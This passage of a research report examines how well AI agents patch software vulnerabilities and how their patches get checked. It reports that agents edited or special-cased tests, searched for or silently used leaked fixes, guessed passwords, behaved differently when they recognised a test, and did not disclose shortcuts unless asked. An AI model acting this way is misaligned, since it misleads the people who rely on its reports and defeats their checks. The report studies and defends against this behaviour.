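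To avoid old vulnerabilities, 1Password, which sells password and access-management software, used six that had become public between March and May 2026 (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). It chose vulnerabilities that had serious consequences and whose official fixes changed several files, functions or routes through the code. One was Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets a user gain privileges they shouldn't have. Others affected Chrome, the mail server Exim and Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications.

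GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts per vulnerability. The researchers varied the prompts and had the models either write one patch without revising it, revise a patch using a validator, or explore freely. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix, leaving 6,080.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), an August article that the company updated in October, gives the results:

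| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and left other behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, meaning they blocked the route to a dangerous operation without removing the operation. In Spring AI, user input could reach an evaluator that runs it as code. Both models often neutralised selected characters in the input, which may stop the reported attack but not one written with different characters. A sound fix would replace the evaluator with a restricted version. 1Password reports on its research lab's web page that 17% of all patches fixed the flaw robustly.

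Some prompts deliberately gave wrong information about the cause or the fix. Only 15% of patches from those prompts were clean fixes, compared with 31% when the guidance was correct. Repair systems often pass on an automated guess about the cause, and these results suggest that a wrong guess could do considerable harm. The size of the effect is less certain because sources disagree about the figure for correct guidance. 1Password gives 31%, but flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique, quotes the original paper as giving 65.0%, with 15.2% for wrong guidance.

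The security firm Trail of Bits also objected to the setup, in a review summarised in Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*. It found that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. It also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, and presented this as an upper bound on success. This is much higher than 26%, but the mruby patch also blocked the supplied exploit. In the October update, 1Password accepts that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce.

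Other criticism concerns the grading. The two models graded every patch, including their own, and Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the grades. According to flyingpenguin, the paper reports that these automated grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. The graders also had to treat the official fixes as correct, but the first kernel fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error (a limit set one too high or too low). Of 783 patches for Copy Fail, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught it in 24 of those.

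The restrictive prompts probably made the models look worse than they would in a well-run repair process, but the missed kernel errors made the patches look better than they were. The 26.0% is therefore a rough estimate for these six vulnerabilities under these prompts. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* adds that the study didn't test newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Mythos.

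1Password also had a commercial interest in the attention the study received. The study was the first project of the company's new security lab, whose web page shows the main figures above links to product demonstrations. The company did release all the patches and its testing software, so others can grade the patches again.

Some critics have competing interests too. The 1Password researchers who did the study had criticised patches from Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative in which Trail of Bits was a partner. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes this partnership and that the researchers had all previously worked at Trail of Bits. Hussain, who also used to work there, faults the study for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research.

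### How often human security patches are defective

None of these studies had people fix the same vulnerabilities under the same conditions. The best-known figures for human patches come from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017), which covered more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. Li and Paxson found that 7% of the fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way, a total of about 12% if no fix had both defects.

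This 12% and PVBench's 42% come from different kinds of patches, so they don't show that agents are three and a half times as likely to be wrong as developers. Li and Paxson studied fixes that developers had adopted after whatever review each project required. PVBench's figure covers patches that had passed only automatic checks, and FLAWED's covers every attempt, including patches that a simple test might have rejected.

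The standards also differ. A study of past fixes can easily miss defects that nobody has noticed. PVBench would fail an otherwise sound patch for printing the wrong message, but the developers' own patches would have a failure rate of zero because the developers wrote the tests to match them.

The failure rates for agents can't be pooled either, because the studies selected vulnerabilities differently. PVBench required each vulnerability to have a developer test, PatchBench required the cause to lie away from the crash, and FLAWED required a complicated fix. FLAWED's 6,080 patches also cover only six vulnerabilities, about 1,000 for each. Success varied considerably among the six, so a different six could have given a very different average, however many patches the models wrote for each.

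## Agents that change the check or fit their code to it

Most of the wrong patches described so far were attempted fixes that happened to pass the check. An agent can also pass the check without working out a fix, by editing or deleting the test, writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers (special-casing), or copying the published fix.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) defines tampering to include changes to the tests themselves, stored expected outputs, sample files and the markers that tell the test program to skip a test. Locking the test files is therefore not enough if the agent can still change the stored expected outputs.

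The patch alone may not show whether an agent took a shortcut or made a mistake. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents visible tests of individual features, then runs held-out tests that combine the features. Some agents stored the visible tests in a lookup table, while others built features that worked separately but didn't share data. Both programs do worse on the held-out tests, though only the lookup table is clearly a shortcut. The difference matters for prevention, because better tests can catch an honest mistake, but an agent that edits tests can edit the better ones too.

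### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures shortcuts without guessing at intent. The researchers altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong, so a function that should return 2 for some input must, for example, return 3 to pass. In the "conflicting" version, the test requires both 2 and 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an agent can pass only by breaking these instructions.

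They made 349 tasks of each version from SWE-bench Verified and 103 of each from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. The agents could read and edit the tests and could resubmit after a failure. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 passed 50% and 49% of the conflicting versions. On the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, where the agents had no tools, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

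Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including special-casing, objects that counted as equal to any text, and functions that gave a different answer the second time a test called them.

Newer models still take such shortcuts, at very different rates. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran three of Anthropic's current models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Every pass came from special-casing, and no model passed a conflicting task. Sonnet passed 43% of the one-off tasks.

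Repeated failure doesn't seem to have prompted this. Of the 55 special cases Ghosh examined, 16 were in the agent's first version of the code, written before it had run any test. The number of consecutive failed test runs also didn't distinguish the agents that took the shortcut from those that didn't. The models could read the tests and often wrote the special case soon after seeing the contradiction.

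All these rates describe what agents do when no honest fix can pass the check, so they do not estimate how often agents take shortcuts in ordinary work.

### What instructions and access to the tests changed

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports similar results on a different set of impossible coding tasks. Since the tasks differ, the rates in this table are comparable only within a row.

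| Change | Model | Shortcut rate before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to stop and explain any flawed test | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Given the option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Given the option to stop and ask for a human | o3 | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Told not to take shortcuts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
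| Told not to take shortcuts | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Told that an AI will review the session | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 13% | Ghosh |
| Told not to special-case tests | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 2% | Ghosh |

Sonnet passed about as many of the original, solvable tasks with the added sentences as without them. But instructions do not work reliably across models or tasks. The strict prompt that reduced GPT-5's rate to 1% on the short problems left o3's at 33%, and GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks was 54% even with a strict prompt. The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

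Zhong and colleagues also restricted access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut the shortcut rate to near zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored most of the lost performance and worked well on Opus 4.1, which had mainly edited tests. It did not stop special-casing, because an agent that can read a test can still fit its code to that test.

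### Looking up the published fix

Many benchmark tasks come from bugs that developers fixed long ago, and the fix may still be in the project's later history or online. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave agents 20 difficult tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with the later history removed and the network blocked. Nearly every model still searched for the fix in at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, made essentially no such attempts.

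The searches found nothing, so Gui measured attempts rather than successes. Some flagged actions, such as listing installed libraries, can also be ordinary engineering, and Gui interprets them that way in a task about a faulty build.

Gui found that agents searched for fixes more on harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that agents took more shortcuts on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Both results can be right, because an agent searches for a fix when it can't work one out, but it must usually solve the rest of an impossible task before it can get past the contradictory test.

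Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a test in which the fix remained in the agent's working environment, for instance in a newer release of the same package. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked fix without telling the user.

Copying a published fix is often good maintenance, but like a memorised patch, it is weak evidence that the agent can repair new bugs. The FLAWED study left out attempts in which the agent appeared to search for a published fix.

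### Models that recognise a test

A low shortcut rate in an experiment may not carry over to ordinary use if the model can tell it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick and tentative study, tested models on tasks with an obvious shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. In one task, adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

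Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, point to a similar problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts contained internal signs that the model thought it was being tested and let this influence a choice. Anthropic said little about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse.

OpenAI tested a related behaviour, whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. This evaluation does not measure whether models edit tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

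### How training on test verdicts can teach shortcuts

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program runs the tests, and training makes the steps in a passing attempt more likely in future. Code that passes by special-casing the tests earns the same reward as a real fix.

Some methods reward a shortcut most strongly where honest work fails. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at each task, and the training scores each attempt against the group:

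score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, earning 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts pass, each passing attempt scores 1. If seven honest attempts fail and one passes through a shortcut, the shortcut scores about 2.6. On an impossible task, training can reinforce only shortcuts.

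During the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic monitored how often the model obtained an answer or hidden test from outside the task. On a large family of coding environments, the model did this and earned a reward for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common, at roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for the recent models on shared environments. Most attempts therefore earned no reward, but that depends on how well the environments block them.

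In some environments for operating a computer's graphical interface, a few tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, and the training rewarded attempts to guess one. Anthropic's models also guessed passwords when it tested them in other environments without this flaw. This suggests that the habit spread, but every production Claude model guessed in every trial, so there was no unaffected model for comparison. Anthropic then found that about half of its computer-use environments rewarded or allowed shortcuts, and temporarily removed those environments from future training. It had tested new environments with older models, which were not capable enough to find some of the flaws.

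Gui also suggests that models learned to search for published fixes in training environments that leaked the answer, but did not test this explanation.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a design that can measure the effect more directly. The researchers train four small open models on 1,461 programming problems with rewards from an evaluator that has known flaws. A strict evaluator checks the same programs but does not affect the reward. If the pass rate rises faster under the flawed evaluator than under the strict one, the model is learning the flaws as well as the task. The researchers give the models information about the flaws beforehand, so the experiment can't show how often a model would discover them unaided.

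The clearest controlled comparison of side effects comes from earlier research cited by Ghosh, in which shortcuts learned in real coding environments led to broader misbehaviour. A second training run in the same environments penalised shortcuts, and scores for other misbehaviour did not rise.

### When the test is wrong

Sometimes editing a test is the right repair. In two of the Sorald cases described earlier, the tests failed because they expected the faulty behaviour that the patch had removed. If an agent is not allowed to change such a test, it has to abandon a correct patch, stop and report the conflict, or write code that satisfies the faulty test.

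In Ghosh's experiment, one of the supposedly sound control tasks accidentally included a test that contradicted the task's description. In three runs, the agents fitted their code to the incorrect test.

Edits to tests can be hard to judge, and some that *ImpossibleBench* counts as cheating are accurate repairs that the agent had no permission to make. In one case, the researchers had altered a test in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, to require that copying an object change a value that should stay the same. Claude Sonnet 3.7 restored the correct requirement and explained why the altered one was wrong, but the instructions prohibited the edit.

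The *Truthgate* pilot compared prompts with different rules on editing tests and reporting failure, using a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and simple programs with one contradictory test. When the prompt did not prohibit test edits, the agent edited the contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs and said so each time. When the prompt prohibited edits and asked the agent to say if the tests could not all pass, it reported the failure in all 12 runs. When the prompt prohibited edits without making that request, the agent declared the task done in 4 of 12 runs, though it disclosed the problem.

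A ban on test edits therefore works better when the agent can report a faulty test. The repair must still wait until someone looks at the report. None of these studies measures how often a correct fix needs a test edit, so the total delay is unknown.

### Protecting the check

A team can let an agent propose changes to tests without letting those changes decide whether its patch passes:

- **Keep the check out of reach.** The agent gets read-only copies of the tests, expected outputs and test settings. P2Patch, for example, runs its checks from a separate controlling program and protects the files they depend on.
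- **Restore the originals before judging.** The judge copies the patched code into a clean environment after the agent has stopped, puts back the original tests and runs them there. Ghosh used a similar arrangement, with hidden tests on a copy of the agent's work.
- **Review test changes separately.** The agent submits any test edit as its own proposal, with a reason, and a reviewer compares it with the documentation or the bug report. If the reviewer approves it, the judge uses the new test.

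It also helps to ask the agent what it did. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet and Opus did not mention their special cases unprompted in any of 52 runs. When the researcher asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 runs where they had used one.

The value of protecting the check can be expressed in the earlier formula. Suppose that an untouched check passes a share f of wrong patches, and that in a share m of the remaining cases the agent tampers with the check to get a pass. The share of wrong patches that pass is then:

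f + (1 − f)m

If an incorrect patch passes the unaltered check with probability f = 0.2, and the agent alters the check to let through a patch that would otherwise fail with probability m = 0.1, an incorrect patch passes with probability 0.28. If half of all candidates are correct and every correct one passes, a passing patch is correct with probability 0.78. Fully protecting the check from changes reduces m to zero and raises that probability to 0.83, but f remains 0.2.

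Protecting the check can't reduce f because it doesn't change what the check contains. Sonnet 5.5 left the tests intact when it special-cased their inputs, so restoring the original tests would have made no difference. The faulty patch for PHP's range() didn't alter any tests either. Catching either patch requires a test with a different input or a different expected result.

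## Searching for new failures and proving their absence

After an agent submits a patch, a team can look for failures on inputs that the agent never considered. The team can attack the patched program, run it on thousands of generated inputs, or compare its output with another version's. Any failure they find is new evidence, because the agent couldn't have fitted the patch to an input that didn't exist yet. Finding no failure is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how good the search was. A formal proof can cover every input, but it proves only the stated property, and someone has to state that property correctly.

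### How P2Patch attacks its own patches

P2Patch, the system that Iranmanesh and colleagues built to avoid oracle reuse, has two agents. One of them, the exploiter, attacks the program, and the other, the patcher, repairs it. A separate controlling program runs whatever they submit and decides whether an attack worked. A repair goes as follows:

1. The exploiter receives a description of the weakness and writes a working exploit. If three attempts fail, the run ends without a patch.
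2. The patcher edits the program until the exploit no longer works. It gets at most two corrections.
3. The exploiter attacks the patched program, looking for another way to exploit the same weakness.
4. If the new exploit works, it becomes a permanent requirement. The patcher must block both it and the original exploit, and then the exploiter attacks again, for up to four rounds.
5. The controlling program replays all the exploits found along the way and rejects the patch if an earlier one works again. It also runs the project's tests to see whether the patch broke anything that worked before.

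In most repair loops, the agent tries to fix the same failing test or crash, however many patches it writes. In P2Patch, each patch that passes becomes the next target to attack. Like a hidden test, a new exploit is no longer independent evidence once the patcher has revised the code to block it, so the next patch has to be tested with a new attack.

Each run of an exploit has one of three outcomes. "Reproduced" means the exploit ran and did its harm, and "blocked" means it ran but did no harm. "Inconclusive" means the run established neither, for example because the program didn't compile, the run timed out, or a file was missing.

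Neither agent gets credit for an inconclusive run. If a patch stops the program from compiling, the exploit can do no harm, and a judge with only two outcomes might record the attack as blocked, which would let the patcher succeed by breaking the build. The PHP test harness that Qi and colleagues examined in 2015 could similarly record a crash as a success. Counting an inconclusive run as reproduced would also be wrong, because every tool failure would then look like a security hole.

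### A path check that needed fixing twice

To illustrate the problem, Iranmanesh and colleagues use plexus-utils, a Java library found in many build tools. One of its functions unpacks archives into a folder. In a file path, two dots mean the parent folder, so an archive entry named `../escape.txt` ends up outside the intended folder. An attacker could use this to overwrite other files.

The developers' 2016 fix rejected an entry unless its full path started with the path of the extraction folder. That stops `../escape.txt`, and also longer chains of dots that lead further up. But the check compares characters, not whole folder names:

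```
Extraction folder:  /tmp/x/target
Attacker's file:    /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f
```

The check accepts the attacker's path because it starts with the same characters as the folder's path, even though the file is in a neighbouring folder. An entry named `../target_EVIL/f` is enough to reach that folder.

In 2025 the developers replaced the check with one that converts both paths to a standard form and adds a separator to the end of the folder's path before comparing them. The attacker's path doesn't start with `/tmp/x/target/`, so the new check rejects it. By then the gap had been open for nine and a half years, and someone had rediscovered it and reported it as a new vulnerability.

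The developers had understood the weakness in 2016 and put the check in the right place, but replaying the reported attack could not have shown them that the boundary was wrong. But the example doesn't show that P2Patch's loop is necessary, because in the experiment an agent that wrote a single patch without seeing any exploit also blocked the path that the 2016 fix had left open.

### What the attacks found

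The researchers tested P2Patch on 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ projects. Both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In 41 of the 101 runs, the exploiter found a bypass after the patch had blocked the original exploit. A tool that tested only the original exploit would have accepted all 41 patches.

Later patches were no harder to bypass. Of the 41 revised programs, another attack succeeded against 15, a third against 8 of those, and a fourth against 4 of those 8, when the search reached its limit on rounds. The 41% may overstate how many bypasses were distinct, because the controlling program rejected only exact repeats of earlier attacks, so a new exploit could be an old one in a different encoding.

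The researchers scored the final patches with human-written attacks that neither agent had seen. One set contained attacks that the project's official fix stops. The other set, which existed for 40 of the vulnerabilities, contained attacks that still work after the official fix. They compared the patches with ones the same model wrote in a single pass, without any exploits.

| | Single pass | P2Patch | Vulnerabilities where P2Patch did better / the same / worse |
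|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attacks that the official fix stops | 78.1% | 84.7% | 17 / 81 / 3 |
| Blocked attacks that the official fix leaves open | 42.1% | 62.5% | 11 / 27 / 2 |
| Average cost per vulnerability | $0.45 | $2.09 | |

Most cases were ties, so the improvement in the first row comes from 20 vulnerabilities. P2Patch did better on a net 14 of 101. At an extra $1.64 per vulnerability, each additional vulnerability with better coverage cost about $12. This is cheap for a serious security hole, but the experiment doesn't show whether spending the same money on a stronger model or several separate patches would have achieved more.

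The researchers also ran P2Patch without the later attacks, to separate the effect of the loop from the effect of giving the patcher a working exploit. The initial exploit made no statistically detectable difference. The loop raised coverage by 3.8 percentage points on the first set and 15.4 on the second, mostly in the first two rounds, and never lowered it.

Starting from one exploit can even narrow a repair. For a flaw in Hutool, a Java library, the patcher fixed only the route that the exploit used. Its patch blocked one of the five attacks that the official fix stops, while the single-pass patch blocked four. The exploiter found no bypass, so the loop never widened the patch.

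That case also shows that failing to find a bypass doesn't prove that none exists. For a flaw in DependencyCheck, a tool that scans software for vulnerable components, the exploiter again found no bypass, even though four of six held-out attacks still worked.

Here, f in the earlier formula is the share of wrong patches that the exploiter fails to bypass. If 60% of the patches are correct to begin with, rejecting the ones it bypasses raises the share of correct patches to 75% when it bypasses half of the wrong ones, but only to 62.5% when it bypasses a tenth of them.

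A low bypass rate can therefore mean that the patches are good or that the attacks are weak. Of the four models the researchers tried, GLM 5.2 had the highest bypass rate (47% of runs) and also the best final coverage (92.1% and 79.5% on the two sets). GPT-5.6-luna had the lowest bypass rate (31%) but produced an accepted patch for only 66 of the 101 vulnerabilities. Human reviewers rejected another 26 of its patches that had passed every automatic check. Each model both wrote the patches and attacked them, so it may also have missed the same attacks in both roles.

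The official fixes left some attacks open, which raises doubts about using a developer's fix as the standard of correctness. The researchers traced 23 such gaps through the projects' histories. Developers had later closed 14 of them, after a median of just over two years. The other nine were still open in August 2026, and the researchers reported them to the projects. Several of these gaps may not be usable in an attack, because they can be reached only through a library function or command-line tool that an outsider might be unable to call.

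### Judging patches with other teams' exploits

In the AI Cyber Challenge, organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, the attacks came instead from other contestants. In the August 2025 final, systems built by seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours to find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the contest using the systems' code and the organisers' records. The scored projects contained 63 prepared vulnerabilities, most written for the contest so that models couldn't have seen the fixes in training.

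In the semifinal, each team had to submit its patches with exploits it had found itself. This put teams that were good at patching but poor at finding bugs at a disadvantage, so in the final the organisers instead tested each patch against every team's exploits for that vulnerability, plus their own. A patch had to stop all of them and pass the functional tests. This is a much stronger test than replaying one exploit, because different systems tend to trigger the same fault in different ways. But if no other team had found the vulnerability, a patch faced only the organisers' exploits and perhaps its own team's.

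Running more exploits can't reveal a patch that is secure but changes what the program does. To see how often automatic checks miss errors of either kind, the reviewers ran two simpler agents, Claude Code and a minimal patching agent called MultiRetrieval, on the 63 vulnerabilities under ideal conditions. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and started with a working exploit. Two people inspected the patches that had compiled, stopped the exploit and passed the functional tests. They found errors in 20 of 53 cases for Claude Code (37.7%) and 26 of 57 for MultiRetrieval (45.6%).

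Zhang and colleagues describe these as shares of patches, but they seem to be shares of vulnerabilities. In the review, Claude Code correctly patched 33 vulnerabilities and MultiRetrieval 31, exactly the numbers left after subtracting the errors. Each agent ran three times on every vulnerability, and one correct patch was enough for a success. If these are shares of vulnerabilities, the error rate for a single patch could be higher.

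Some patches put a fixed limit on how many times a loop could run without fixing what made it endless. Others stopped the crash but damaged the output. A patch to libavif, an image library, produced the wrong colours along image edges. A patch to Commons Compress, which unpacks archives, was supposed to reject dangerous links but instead rewrote relative links as absolute ones.

*PatchBench* cites a study of this contest for an error range of 16% to 38%, but that range doesn't appear in the February 2026 version of the review. The upper figure matches the rate for Claude Code, which was not a contestant. The lower one may come from Team Atlanta, the winner, because the organisers counted 16.2% of its patches as inaccurate. But that count includes patches that failed the automatic checks. It also includes redundant patches, because the organisers credited only the smallest set that covered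 all the vulnerabilities. The contest scores therefore don't show how many of the teams' accepted patches were wrong.

The teams that did best on the organisers' accuracy measure usually tested each patch with several exploits, fuzzed it, or used a model to criticise it. Shellphish fuzzed each patch for five minutes, and none of its 11 patches that counted were inaccurate. The reviewers attribute this partly to strict filtering and to which vulnerabilities Shellphish patched, and they don't conclude that fuzzing solved the problem.

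### Fuzzing a patch and comparing it with the real fix

Fuzzing tries far more inputs than a team of attackers could write, but most fuzzers detect only crashes and similar failures. Differential testing can also detect wrong results if there is a trustworthy version to compare with. Meta combined the two in AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 C and C++ crashes with known fixes.

In a trial, Meta had several models try to repair 113 of the simpler crashes. The repair tool accepted a patch if the program compiled and the original input no longer crashed it. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes and compared its internal state with that of the developers' version. Each model produced accepted patches for about 60% of the crashes, but only 5% to 11% of the crashes had a patch that also passed the later checks.

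Security experts then inspected some of the patches by hand. Llama 4 Maverick had produced 73 accepted patches, of which 44 survived the fuzzing. The experts compared those 44 with the developers' fixes:

| Expert judgement | Passed differential test | Failed differential test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong | 7 | 32 |

Fuzzing had removed 29 patches, but 39 of the 44 that remained were wrong. The differential test was much better, rejecting 32 of those 39 and none of the five correct ones. Its f in the earlier formula, the share of wrong patches that pass, was therefore 0.18, and passing it raised the probability that a patch was correct from 11% to 42%. Seven of the 12 patches that passed every check were still wrong, because so few of the patches tested had been correct.

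Comparing two running programs can raise false alarms or miss real differences. Some values, such as times and build numbers, differ between versions for harmless reasons. To avoid flagging these, Meta ran each input three times to find values that vary and ignored any field with "time" or "build" in its name, but this could also hide a real difference. If the comparison timed out on both versions, Meta counted them as equivalent. In some cases, the crashing input never reached the comparison point in the developers' version, so there was nothing to compare.

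The models were older ones, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the repair tool could edit only functions on the crash trace, so these success rates probably don't apply to current agents. Meta noticed that models disguised the problem more often when the tool prompted them to retry in the same conversation. The company suggests letting a model report that it can't fix the crash, though this might lead to fewer successful repairs.

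### False alarms from generated tests

A generated test can reject a correct patch if its expected result is wrong or if it uses an input that the program was never meant to handle. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 638 patches for Java bugs, in which a tool generated random inputs and took the expected results from the developers' fixed version. The tests rejected 274 of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled as overfitting, and 16 of the 257 labelled correct.

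When the researchers examined those 16, they found that ten patches were wrong and had been mislabeled. The other six were false alarms, about 2% of the patches still considered correct. That rate is low enough to accept for finding ten errors that people had missed. Some of the false alarms came from invalid inputs, and others from quirks in the developers' own code.

The rate may not hold elsewhere. Most of the PatchDiff differences that researchers inspected remained uncertain, so sending an unclear difference to a reviewer makes more sense than automatically rejecting the patch.

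### When no reference fix exists

The studies above could compare a patch with the developers' fix because they used old bugs. For a new bug, there is no such fix yet. Meta's differential test couldn't run as designed, and nobody could sort held-out attacks by whether the official fix stops them. Expected results have to come from somewhere else:

| Source of expected results | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
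|---|---|---|
| The unpatched program | Working behaviour that the patch broke | Wrong results on inputs that were already failing |
| General rules, such as "never misuse memory" | Crashes that remain or that the patch introduced | Wrong output without a crash |
| Contracts, which state what a function must do | Any result that breaks the contract | Mistakes that the contract doesn't cover |
| Documentation or another implementation | Wrong results, including on inputs that used to fail | Cases where the documentation is silent or the other program is wrong too |

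The unpatched program is always available, but some of its results are wrong, and the judge may not know which. Wu and colleagues report on UnsatGuided, which ran the faulty program on new inputs, recorded the results as tests, and gave those tests to a repair tool. The repairs caused fewer regressions in 16 of the 19 relevant cases. The extra tests did little for incomplete fixes, helping in two cases and making things worse in two. If a test records one of the program's mistakes as the expected result, a correct patch will fail it.

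PATCH-SIM compares the paths that test runs take through the code instead of copying results. It assumes that a good patch changes the program's behaviour more on failing tests than on passing ones. On one set of patches, it rejected 62 of 110 wrong ones and kept all 29 correct ones. But it rejected 16 of 194 patches written by the projects' developers, because a sound repair sometimes reorganises the code that passing tests use.

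General rules, such as that a program should not crash, can be checked without knowing what the program is for. Opad, a tool that generates inputs and looks for crashes and memory errors, rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labelled overfitting. But rejecting a wrong patch helps only if a repair tool can then generate a correct one, and when the researchers built Opad into SPR, one such tool, it led to only one additional correct repair.

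Opad also flagged a valid patch because a generated input triggered an unrelated bug that was already in the program. Running the same input on the unpatched version can show whether a crash is new. If both versions crash, someone still has to work out whether the cause is the original fault, which would mean the repair is incomplete, or a different one.

Contracts are more informative, but most projects don't have them. For example, a contract for a sorting function could require the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which a tool called Pex searched for inputs that made patched functions break their contracts. In the same study, larger test suites reduced overfitting but could lower the number of correct repairs, because running the tests left the repair tool less time to try other patches.

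For PHP's range(), where the manual describes the right result, only the last row of the table would have been enough.

### What a formal proof guarantees

Testing can't try every input, even for small programs. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need 38 million years to try them all. A formal proof covers every input by reasoning about the code. It starts from a precise description of how the programming language or processor behaves and derives the desired property in small logical steps.

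A program called a proof checker then verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model can safely write such proofs even if it sometimes produces nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. The checker is small enough for people to examine closely.

Retrying is much safer with a sound checker than with tests, because an agent can't get a false statement past the checker, however many attempts it makes. A wrong patch can still pass if the specification, the precise statement of what the program must do, is wrong or incomplete.

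Proofs used to take years of expert work, which ruled them out for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz and that the proofs run to 180 million lines. No person could check that many lines, but no one needs to because the proof checker does it.

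The proofs cover 239 entry points, the small programs through which OSS-Fuzz feeds inputs to a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each proof shows the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB, whereas a fuzzer can only test a sample of those inputs.

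The guarantee has limits, even if every proof is valid:

- **It applies to particular entry points.** Library code that they don't reach could still crash.
- **It applies to a model of the computer.** The proofs assume a RISC-V processor and a Linux system that behave as described. Because they concern the compiled program, they don't depend on trusting the compiler, but they also don't carry over automatically to a version compiled for another processor.
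- **It covers crashes, not correct results.** An unpacking function that ignored its input and did nothing would meet the specification easily.

The last limit matters most for repair. The specification in effect applies the PoC replay's weak oracle to every input. Such a proof would rule out guards that are too narrow, the most common failure in *PatchBench*'s review of Codex, but it would not rule out a patch like the one for range().

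### When the agent also writes the specification

A stronger specification can cover results as well as crashes, but someone has to write it, and a proof checker can't tell whether it expresses what people want. The plexus-utils flaw shows how easily it can go wrong. Here are two possible specifications for unpacking an archive:

- **A:** The path of every file written starts with the path of the extraction folder.
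- **B:** Every file written is inside the extraction folder.

A looks like a more precise version of B. The original code fails A because `../escape.txt` ends up somewhere else. The 2016 fix satisfies A because it checks exactly that condition. An agent could therefore prove that the fix meets A for every possible archive, but an attacker could still write files to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL`.

A specification can contain the same misreading as the patch, as an agent's own tests could have for SymPy, and a proof wouldn't reveal it. A reviewer who hears that a patch is proved correct may even look at it less carefully.

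Even B is incomplete, because a patch that extracts nothing satisfies it. A full specification would also require the function to unpack every legitimate entry with its contents intact. A reviewer can catch some such omissions by trying to prove that an obviously useless program meets the specification. If the proof succeeds, the specification is too weak.

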